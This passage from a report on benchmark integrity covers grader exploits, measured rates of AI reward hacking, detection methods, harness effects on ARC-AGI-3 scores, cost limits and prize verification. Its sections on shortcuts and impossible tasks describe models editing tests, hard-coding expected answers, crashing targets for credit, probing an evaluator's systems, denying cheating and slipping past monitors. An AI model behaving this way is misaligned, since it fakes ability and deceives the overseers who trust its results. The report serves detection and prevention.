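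The difference came mostly from the original designs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the first repair banned files with certain names. The new exploit used other names and still passed 400 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, the first repair cut off network access and moved the software that interprets the test results out of the agent's container. There the new exploit passed only 171 of 731 tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader's evidence came from a process, container or user account separate from the agent's.

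The successful repairs are less conclusive than they look. Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks because they had held up best in the first round. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The same coding agent, Claude Code, both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles.

Wang and colleagues did not show that leading models use these exploits in ordinary tests, and they acknowledge that models might find some of them hard to construct. Published scores on the nine benchmarks could therefore still mostly reflect legitimate solutions.

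This is less reassuring for a contest administrator, because a contestant can write an exploit by hand and hide it in an entry. An evaluator testing a commercial model mainly needs to know how often models take shortcuts on their own.

### How often models take shortcuts

METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often, or about 30% of the time, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 took a shortcut in every run. When asked to write a fast program, for example, o3 wrote one that fetched the correct answer the grader had already calculated and stopped the grader from timing it properly.

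The difference is probably due in part to o3 being able to read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to get around and may have suggested the idea. METR adds that the tasks may have been harder and that the harness was different. Wang and colleagues quote the rate of over 30% as if it covered METR's runs in general, which makes shortcuts seem far more common than METR found.

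People took the same tests and were offered payment for high scores. METR knows of only one who used a shortcut like o3's. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR saw this on rare occasions.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search its records of past tests for shortcuts. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer during the test, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, models passed through solution contamination in at least 0.1% of records and through grader gaming in at least 0.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models passed by looking up the answer in at least 0.3% of records.

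The rate was much higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. The task was to attack a server through a specified weakness, but some models crashed it with a generic attack and still received credit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. In its hacking tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and suggests that how a developer trains a model matters at least as much. AISI manually reviews the records before publishing a score and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results.

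Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks for what they call protocol validity, which means that a system needs the intended ability to get a good score under the test's actual conditions. Their audit tool, HackDetect, checked each record for a shortcut that the test had left open, signs that the agent used it, and credit for the result. Opening a hidden answer file without using it would not count as a violation, but giving credit for an invalid submission would, even if the agent had not tried to cheat.

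| Records | Audited | With undeserved credit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Five benchmarks, suspicious records only | 478 | 55 | 11.5% |
| The other eight benchmarks | 1,377 | 21 | 1.5% |

The overall rate is 18%, but it isn't very informative because 331 of the 431 cases come from one benchmark. In most of those, the agent found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution, which is contamination during the test rather than an attack on the grader. The 494 records also include only passing attempts, out of 960 in all. The 11.5% figure doesn't measure how common shortcuts are on those five benchmarks, because Shao and colleagues had picked out suspicious records beforehand.

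Undeserved credit can raise a score substantially. On Frontier Science, answers that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.403 for the rest. Shao and colleagues made five such comparisons and found gains between 0.45 and 1.00. They could compare scores only where one without the shortcut was available, so these gains are examples, not averages for the benchmarks.

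### Tasks with no honest solution

All of these rates depend on somebody recognising a shortcut in a record. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that problem by using tasks that no one can pass honestly. Each is an ordinary coding task with a test changed to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires it to say that 7 is not prime. The agent is told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and report any that are wrong. An agent that does so scores zero, so any pass must come from a shortcut.

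GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong value, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On 103 shorter tasks with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tests and returned the expected answer.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On short tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%.

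METR found that instructions hardly reduced shortcuts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces some of METR's figures. On one RE-Bench task, o3 planned a shortcut in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with the original prompt, and in 19 of 20 (95%) when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the difference may be due to chance.

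Zhong and colleagues' strict prompt may have worked better because it gave the agent something else to do. Another of their experiments supports this. When agents could end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

A model that cheats on impossible tasks, which have no honest solution, might not cheat on solvable ones. In a related objection, the post *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* argues that impossible tasks test how models handle bad specifications, and that models also take shortcuts on GSO, a benchmark that requires them to make real code run faster. Impossible tasks therefore can't show how much a particular score is inflated.

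Impossible tasks are still useful for detecting cheating. An administrator could mix 20 of them into an ordinary test, and a system that cheats on 10% of such tasks would have an 88% chance of passing at least one. But these tasks need a secure test environment. AISI once made a hacking task unsolvable by mistake, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert, but the model did no damage.

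### Closing off the grader

Separating the agent from the grader is the strongest defence against tampering, because it works even if nobody notices the attempt. ARC Prize bans running code by default, which helps because a model that can only choose legal moves in a game has little opportunity to interfere with the score. But most software benchmarks couldn't adopt such a ban.

Separation can also reduce legitimate performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, cheating on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original ones. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. This prevented tampering, but agents could still write code that detects a test and returns the expected value. The grader can catch such code by running additional hidden tests with different values.

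Testing with a do-nothing agent takes much less work, and designers can do it in an afternoon. The agent submits an empty answer to every task, and any credit it receives points to a flaw in the scoring. This test would have exposed a fault in WildClawBench, where Shao and colleagues found an empty submission that had received full marks. However, it won't find flaws that an agent has to take action to exploit.

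### Reading the records

Once a test has run, evaluators can look for shortcuts in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. Long tasks produce too much text for people to read, so evaluators usually have a language model flag suspicious passages. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with models that flag too much and using people's corrections to refine them. Several models should review each transcript, and they do better when given the intended solution.

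METR tried two methods for detecting shortcuts on the same set of runs by an earlier Claude model. A search for unusually high scores found three real cases, and a language model found four. Two of these were the same, so the methods found five different cases. A standard estimate for two overlapping searches, 3 × 4 ÷ 2, gives a total of six. The true number may well be higher, because the formula assumes that the methods miss cases independently, but both would probably miss a subtle shortcut. Both methods also raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs people should read.

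Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In 2025, o3 still described its shortcuts openly, but METR warned that this might not last. A developer who penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

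### Checking how a pass was earned

Reviewers can also check every pass, whether or not it looks suspicious. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies four checks to passes that a benchmark has already recorded.

1. They run the grader again on the saved work and see whether it still passes.
2. They trace where the answer came from, for example from a calculation the agent ran or a file it read.
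3. They compare the agent's closing report with what happened.
4. They run the agent five times and see whether the result changes.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 passes met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 76 of 180 did. The other passes did not necessarily involve cheating. The most common problem on Terminal-Bench was an unstable result, which affected 68 of the 180 passes.

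The second check looks for shortcuts. On Agents' Last Exam, it found no traceable work behind the answer in 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues read all 49 of Sol's flagged runs, including some that had not passed, and confirmed every flag. The check clears a run if the task allows a direct answer. A flag shows that the work is missing, but not that the model meant to cheat.

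Automated detectors vary widely in reliability. The table compares how many known cases three of them caught.

| Detector | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model monitors | Passes on short impossible tasks | 86–89% |
| Language-model monitors | Passes on impossible SWE-bench tasks | 42–65% |
| HackDetect | Copied solutions on Frontier Science | 29 of 38 (76%) |
| Answer tracing | Planted answers with no source in the record | 36 of 38 (95%) |
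| Answer tracing | Planted answers that the agent's code wrote out | 2 of 45 (4%) |

Shortcuts that resemble normal work are the hardest to catch. In one case, an agent did the opposite of what the task asked and said it wanted to keep the program compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted this explanation. When a detector finds no shortcuts, that is weak evidence that there were none unless the administrator knows how often it misses shortcuts of this kind. Detectors can also flag honest work, as HackDetect did for 2 of 12 honest solutions.

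### Whether a clever shortcut counts as ability

Evaluators who find shortcuts still have to decide how to score them. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR was measuring Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the low figure counts cheating as failure and the high one counts it as success, but METR considers neither reliable.

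An agent that passes a bug-fixing test by looking up old fixes hasn't shown that it can repair a bug nobody has fixed before, which is usually what a high score is supposed to mean. In other settings, a shortcut can reasonably count as success. A company with a faulty program may be glad if an agent finds the fix in a newer version of the code, as a sensible programmer might. In a hacking test, breaking into the grader demonstrates hacking.

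Evaluators define cheating differently. AISI counts actions that fall outside the task's scope or break its rules. CAISI also counts shortcuts that break no stated rule, because it wants to know whether the score measures what the evaluator intended. NIST, the US standards agency that publishes CAISI's work, adds on a background page that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that stick to the intended task.

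A task in AutoLab shows why the stated rules matter. The agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order, and was told that the best known design is public. It submitted the published design and received full marks. Shao and colleagues classify this result as misleading. The agent did what it was asked if the task was to supply a good network. But if the score was meant to measure whether the agent could discover one, the designers should have ruled out published designs or chosen a problem without a published answer.

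CAISI rewrote its instructions for CVE-Bench to make the rules clearer. The old version limited models to the information they were given. The new one lets them download and inspect the target's source code, but not look up analyses of the weakness or ready-made attacks. Under the new instructions, crashing the server without exploiting that weakness counts as a failure. CAISI found that clearer rules like these also reduced false alarms when it reviewed transcripts.

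An administrator then has to decide separately whether the entry followed the rules and whether the certificate would be true. A contestant who wins through a loophole in the rules may have a fair claim to the prize, even though the entry lacks the ability being certified. The rules can prevent this conflict by stating that a score counts only if the entry did the task as described, and by naming who decides whether it did.

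Counting a shortcut as a failure is safe for a prize, but it can understate a system's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if it had needed to. This matters for a safety threshold, where 11.3 hours would be a poor upper limit on Sol's ability. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task is better. If that is impossible, the evaluator should publish the score under both counting rules.

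### Before release

An administrator can use the following checklist before opening a benchmark to agents.

1. State what the agent may read, change and look up, and put the same rules in its prompt.
2. Run the grader outside the agent's environment, on a copy of the agent's work.
3. Remove reference answers, old versions of the code that reveal them, and permissions the task doesn't need.
4. Run one agent that does nothing and another that answers at random, and explain every point they score.
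5. Have someone attack the grader, and repeat the attack after each repair.
6. Plant some impossible tasks, and give agents a way to report them.
7. Measure how many known shortcuts the transcript reviewer misses, and have a person read any run that could decide a prize.
8. Decide how shortcuts will count before the first result comes in.

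## Fixing the tools, memory and budget of the test

Even with a secure grader and unseen questions, a model's score depends on how the test is set up. On the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The results differ because a harness controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. The tester also chooses how long the model may reason and how much it may spend. Administrators need to fix these conditions before the test and publish them with the score.

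### What the harness controls

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. When it plays a game, the harness sends it a prompt before every move, and that prompt has to include any information about earlier moves that the model will use. The prompt has a maximum length, so the harness developer has to choose what to keep.

Suppose a model presses a key, sees a blue block move left and an orange one move right, and infers that they mirror each other. Before the next move, the harness can return the model's full reasoning, a short note about the mirroring, or only the key press. If it returns only the key press, the model has to work out the mirroring again. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a real game of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote down the reflection rule by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions. Its predecessor,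 Opus 4.7, never stated the rule and took 136 actions.

The wording of the prompt can also affect what a model carries forward from one step to the next. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only a move, such as "ACTION1", which left them no notes to use later. In June 2026 it added an explicit statement to the prompt that the model's text would be carried forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, and the old prompt probably lowered some companies' scores more than others'.

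When METR made a similar change, moving its time-horizon tests to new software, it instead re-evaluated models under the new set-up, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An administrator who can't afford this can start a new column on the leaderboard.

Tools matter as much as memory. A model that can run code could build a copy of a game and search it for the shortest solution. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default and has committed to declaring any tools it enables.

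Most leading models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before replying. ARC Prize often tests several levels, but its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only one on the games, so Opus 5 might have scored higher at another. The opposite problem is a score from a level that customers can't buy. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% by using such a level.

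A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring technical failures. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instability in the services that give access to models are the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. Suppose a model solves 90 of 120 puzzles, gets 10 wrong and times out on 20. It scores 75% if timeouts count as failures and 90% if the tester leaves them out. ARC Prize counts unfinished tasks as wrong, according to its leaderboard notes, yet it published no ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.8 at its highest effort because of timeouts. Its policy allows it to omit a reasoning level for this reason if it discloses this.

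### From under 1% to 38%

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The official leaderboard gave all models the same prompt and allowed no custom harnesses, according to The Decoder. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. On July 24, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

Five days later, OpenAI published its explanation for Sol's low score. Its models write private reasoning before each reply, and in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex they can refer back to it later. ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

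The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A game frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. A player who needs a hundred moves for a level would no longer have its first frames by the end.

OpenAI turned on two settings. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and "compaction" replaces an overly long conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

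The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had tested Sol on the public games, while Opus 5's score came from the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had raised both scores in the same proportion, Sol would have reached about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. That is a rough estimate, but the published figures don't show that Sol was ahead.

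Chollet answered that general-purpose settings were fair if their makers had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them, but that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were unfair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but accepted it as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official test had disadvantaged OpenAI. It also reported that it was still unclear whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available in Claude's interface.

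### Perfect scores from outside groups

Other developers went much further by building their own harnesses. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the 25 public games, completing all 183 levels, when it ran inside AVO, a coding agent that NVIDIA had first used to speed up software for its chips. AVO runs code, keeps a lasting memory and has a supervisor program that can intervene when progress stalls.

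Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler design, also with Opus 5. The agent writes a plan of moves to a file, and a separate program carries it out and logs the results. The agent can search this log instead of rereading the whole history at every move. The research behind the design used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

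Zeng and colleagues' 99% score also came from the public games. ARC Prize counts none of these results as verified, because the developers ran the tests themselves on games that anyone can study. NVIDIA describes its result as a rise from 30% to 100%, but the 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. The comparison therefore changes both the harness and the games.

These results show that a model scoring 30% in the official test could solve the public games with better memory and tools, but it is unclear how much the builders' familiarity with the games helped. In the Duke tests described earlier, a custom harness succeeded on a game its builders knew and failed completely on an unfamiliar one.

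ARC Prize lists custom harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns against reading scores there as evidence of progress towards AGI. It also predicts that the best general ideas from these harnesses will be absorbed into commercial models. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The technique was first applied from outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1, its first reasoning model.

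### Two official scores

On September 3, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes. The Provider Adapter adds retained reasoning and compaction, using features designed by the model's maker.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
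| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so compaction or another difference between the harnesses probably accounts for much of the gain. To find out, a tester would have to turn the features on one at a time.

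The adapter also saved work on games that Astra could solve either way. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning level in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. In that comparison, the new model had a better memory than the old one. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and announced that it would publish both kinds of score from then on.

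By December, models from three companies had scored above 97%. ARC Prize lists each model's top score without naming the harness, while Faisal reports the scores in the Standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Top score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Faisal confirms that the top scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini came from provider adapters, and Fable's very probably did too. The three models are 31 points apart in the Standard harness but less than 3 points apart in the right-hand column. Someone choosing between them learns more from the Standard scores, because the scores in the right-hand column are too close to the maximum to separate the models.

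### Which question each harness answers

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. If Fable beats Gemini in the Standard harness, a better harness can't be the reason. The Standard harness also limits how much human ingenuity affects the result, since nobody can add a strategy for the games, and it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see.

Identical conditions can still favour one model over another. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning than a model that writes good notes. Gemini gained 48 points from its adapter, while Fable apparently gained 17. The Standard score therefore partly measures note-taking, which is a useful skill but is distinct from the abstraction and reasoning that ARC-AGI-3 is named for.

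The Provider Adapter comes closer to showing what a customer can get the model to do. TNW objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also notes that any developer can use the same documented features, so the distinction matters less than it would for a private harness.

A stronger objection is that outsiders can't inspect the preserved reasoning or see everything a company's servers do with it. Chollet's condition, that nobody developed the settings specifically for ARC-AGI-3, will also become harder to check. OpenAI had no obvious reason to design compaction around these games, but companies now know how much such features can raise their scores.

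The adapter seems the better choice for testing the claim that a model matches untrained people. Human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes the model's reasoning between moves gives it a handicap the testers didn't have. But the adapter gives models an advantage, since nobody summarised the game for the testers.

OpenAI's playbook makes a similar distinction. An evaluator comparing systems should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, while one testing whether a system has an ability should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. If a poor harness hides the ability, the playbook treats the low score as a measurement failure. This is the right view for a safety threshold, but it also benefits OpenAI, whose models gain a lot from its own harness.

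As a compromise for comparisons, the playbook suggests choosing several standard harnesses in advance and running every system in all of them, so that readers can see which differences persist. This multiplies the cost, and the choice of harnesses can favour somebody. For example, OpenAI suggests its own product, Codex, as one common harness for coding tests.

### Money as part of the result

A larger token budget can raise a score without any change to the model. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI's playbook concludes that a score like this is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

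The best-known case is OpenAI's o3 preview in December 2024, which exceeded the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-1 only in its more expensive run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this run used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper one, which counted as within the $10,000 spending limit. Whether o3 had passed therefore depended on whether the milestone included the spending limit.

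Even the cheaper run may have exceeded the limit. Chollet and colleagues later put its cost at $200 per puzzle, or $20,000 for the 100 hidden puzzles. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so there was no retail price to apply, and cost estimates could change after the test. A dollar limit therefore needs a fixed price list.

ARC Prize's stated policy still limits any single run on the semi-private tasks to $10,000, and its leaderboard notes say that only systems below this limit are shown. But the Astra runs in the table cost between $17,332 and $48,090, or $315 to $874 per game. The limit would allow only $182 for each of the 55 games.

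Neither the policy nor the leaderboard notes mention an exception that would reconcile these figures. Opus 4.8 had already gone over $10,000 in June, and ARC Prize said then that it would introduce a strict maximum for each game. Any maximum it applied to Astra was evidently too high to keep a run below $10,000. The policy applies the limit to the run and makes no allowance for donated credits, though credits might explain how a small nonprofit could afford the eight runs in the table, which add up to about $226,000 at retail prices. ARC Prize accepts credits from AI companies and counts costs at retail prices whatever it pays.

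Outside teams that want ARC Prize to verify their systems may spend at most $10,000 running them. If the limit doesn't also apply to large companies, it is unfair to outside teams, and the leaderboard rankings partly reflect budgets. ARC Prize should either enforce the limit or replace it with the one it actually uses.

Enforcing a cost limit would change the scores in ways that are hard to predict. In the Standard harness, Astra cost less at higher reasoning effort because it solved the games in fewer moves and so made fewer requests. A limit of $30,000 would have allowed the run at maximum effort and stopped the other three runs in the table. An administrator who lowers the effort to save money could end up with a higher bill and a worse score.

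A spending limit gets looser as prices fall, because $10,000 buys more computing each year. Limits on tokens avoid this, but models divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Outsiders can at least check spending if it is calculated from retail prices, although a company could lower its prices to make its model look efficient.

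When a system can try a task repeatedly, the average cost of a success is often more informative than the success rate. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected cost of one success is

c ÷ p.

A system that breaks into a server in 2% of attempts, at $50 each, would fall below almost any pass mark. Yet an attacker who can keep trying would pay an average of $2,500 for a successful break-in, and may easily be able to afford that. This calculation assumes that somebody can tell when an attempt has worked, which is usually easy for a break-in but may be difficult for a research report.

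### What a score report should state

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, how they elicited the system's performance and how they checked the result. The disputes over ARC-AGI-3 suggest that evaluators should also report how the published run was chosen and what happened to unfinished tasks. The table applies this longer list to Astra's best score from September.

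| Condition | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|
| Claim | What Astra can do with its maker's memory features |
| Model and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, "high" |
| Tasks | 55 semi-private games |
| Harness and memory | Provider Adapter, which preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations |
| Tools | Legal moves only, under the default policy |
| Action limit | Five times the human baseline on each level |
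| Runs and selection | Best of six reasoning levels, with one run at each |
| Unfinished tasks | Counted as wrong, according to the leaderboard notes |
| Cost | $18,817 at retail prices, above the stated limit |
| Tester | ARC Prize |
| Score | 99.9% |

A report also needs a date and a record of later changes. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 and found that five scores had changed after publication. The ARC-AGI-3 score in the draft sent to journalists was 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, while the published post gave 99.99%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score.

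## Verifying a claimed score and awarding the prize

Even a complete score report depends on its author's honesty, so an administrator awarding money should rerun the test. ARC Prize staff do this for selected leaderboard claims, and Kaggle's computers run the entries to ARC Prize contests.

### From a claim to a badge

If a small team announces that its program solves 90% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ARC Prize will usually list the claim on its Community Leaderboard after a light review, without verifying the score. Its board picks a few extraordinary claims to verify and asks an academic panel for a second opinion when needed. Verifying only a few claims saves money, but the lack of a verified score is therefore not evidence against a system. Picking claims for their high scores also favours lucky results, so even an honest team should expect a somewhat lower score in the rerun.

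If the board picks the claim, the team must publish its complete solution, not just the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It must also package the program to start with one click on Kaggle and finish within 12 hours. ARC Prize's staff read the code before they run it. They would probably notice code that would leak the puzzles or a list of prepared answers. But they can't find memorised answers by reading a network's weights, and if the program calls a commercial model, they can't see what happens on that company's servers.

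The staff then swap the public puzzles for semi-private ones and start the program. This exposes a system that memorised the public puzzles, and it lowers the score of a team that reported the best of many runs. A team that had obtained the semi-private puzzles would still pass, and comparing its public and hidden scores wouldn't help, since it could do equally well on both. ARC Prize also uses a single run instead of an average, so some luck remains in the verified score.

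ARC Prize verifies commercial models in fewer steps. Its staff write a file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, then run the model in ARC Prize's open-source test software. They have no code to audit, because the model runs on its maker's servers. The check is therefore less strict for the companies with the most to gain from a high score than for small teams. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by publishing replays of the models' games and their answers to the public puzzles, with costs and individual scores.

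ARC Prize's deadline for publishing results, 30 days after testing ends, also applies to models already on the market, so a sponsor can't have a bad score held back for longer than that. But a month is long enough for a company's own figure to dominate the launch coverage.

The makers of a verified system may display a badge next to its score. ARC Prize's guidelines don't require the harness, cost or date to appear beside the badge, so OpenAI could put the same badge next to GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% or its score of 99.9%.

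If ARC Prize suspects manipulation, it investigates, and the board recommends a penalty after taking the panel's advice. ARC Prize can remove the result, announce the removal, and impose a ban, which may be permanent. A ban is a serious threat to a company that wants to advertise future scores, but a much weaker one to a contestant who can return under another name. The policy describes no appeal and sets no standard of proof beyond "reason to believe". An accused team could reasonably want both, because some signs of cheating, such as a gap between public and hidden scores, also arise by chance.

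### Independence from the companies tested

When ARC Prize launched its verification programme, it also announced donations from five AI labs. The money was for more and better ARC-AGI-3 games, the software to run them and wider access for researchers. ARC Prize's disclosure rule covers computing credits as well as cash, and donors get no say in what it tests or when it publishes. These rules prohibit trading money for scores, but a nonprofit hoping for another donation next year still has a reason not to offend its donors.

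ARC Prize's recusal rule applies to staff and board members, and it covers shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs at a lab. Including pending jobs is sensible, because an evaluator who is about to join a lab may care more about its score than one who left years ago. But recusal only works for individuals. The foundation itself can't withdraw from decisions about every lab that funds it, so it needs outsiders to check its work.

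ARC Prize announced that an academic panel would audit its testing process. The panel began with four members and was expected to grow, but ARC Prize's policy now lists three: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They review the scoring method, the security of the hidden tasks and the standards for publication, but not every result.

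The panel can therefore object to a bad rule, but it may not notice when ARC Prize breaks its own rules. A reviewer who compared individual results with the policy would easily have caught the GPT-6 Astra runs that ARC Prize published despite its $10,000 cap. The panel wouldn't need to check every result. If one result in ten broke a rule, a careful review of 15 random results would have a 79% chance of finding a violation.

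### Grades of evidence

ARC scores come with very different amounts of checking.

| Kind of score | Who runs the system | Tasks | What ARC Prize checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest result | Kaggle | Private | The score, and the published code of prize candidates |
| Verified, outside team | ARC Prize | Semi-private | The code, the score and its gap from the public score |
| Verified, commercial model | ARC Prize, through the company's servers | Semi-private | The score |
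| Community-listed | The developer | Public | A light review |
| Self-reported | The developer | Public | Nothing |

A community listing is only slightly stronger evidence than a self-reported score, because in both cases the developer ran the test on public tasks. The developer's disclosures can matter more than where the score appears. Zeng and colleagues disclosed their reruns, so readers can judge how much to discount their 99% more easily than they could for a score given without details on a company's launch page.

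Contest results are the strongest evidence in the table, but they come only from the weaker systems, those small enough to run offline on Kaggle.

### How the contests work

Kaggle runs the entries without internet access, which keeps the private puzzles on its own machines. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the limits for ARC-AGI-2. An entry gets four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. Within these limits, the open model Qwen3.8-27B can write about 62,000 tokens for each test grid, which is enough for only one long attempt per grid. Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 contest get one larger card and nine hours.

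Before contestants receive their official private scores, ARC Prize requires them to release their own code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Otherwise, a team that knew it had won could weigh the prize against the value of keeping its method secret. Publication also lets the losing teams, who have a good motive, search the winner's code for cheating. But a company with a valuable method will probably not enter, so the prize certifies the best open entry, which may be well behind the best system.

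Only part of the prize money depends on reaching the milestone. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, the $700,000 grand prize required a perfect score, while ARC Prize guaranteed $75,000 to the five best entries and another $75,000 in two rounds of interim awards. The March 2026 rules for ARC-AGI-2, then in its final year as a contest, guaranteed $500,000 to the top five entries and added a $200,000 bonus for reaching 85%.

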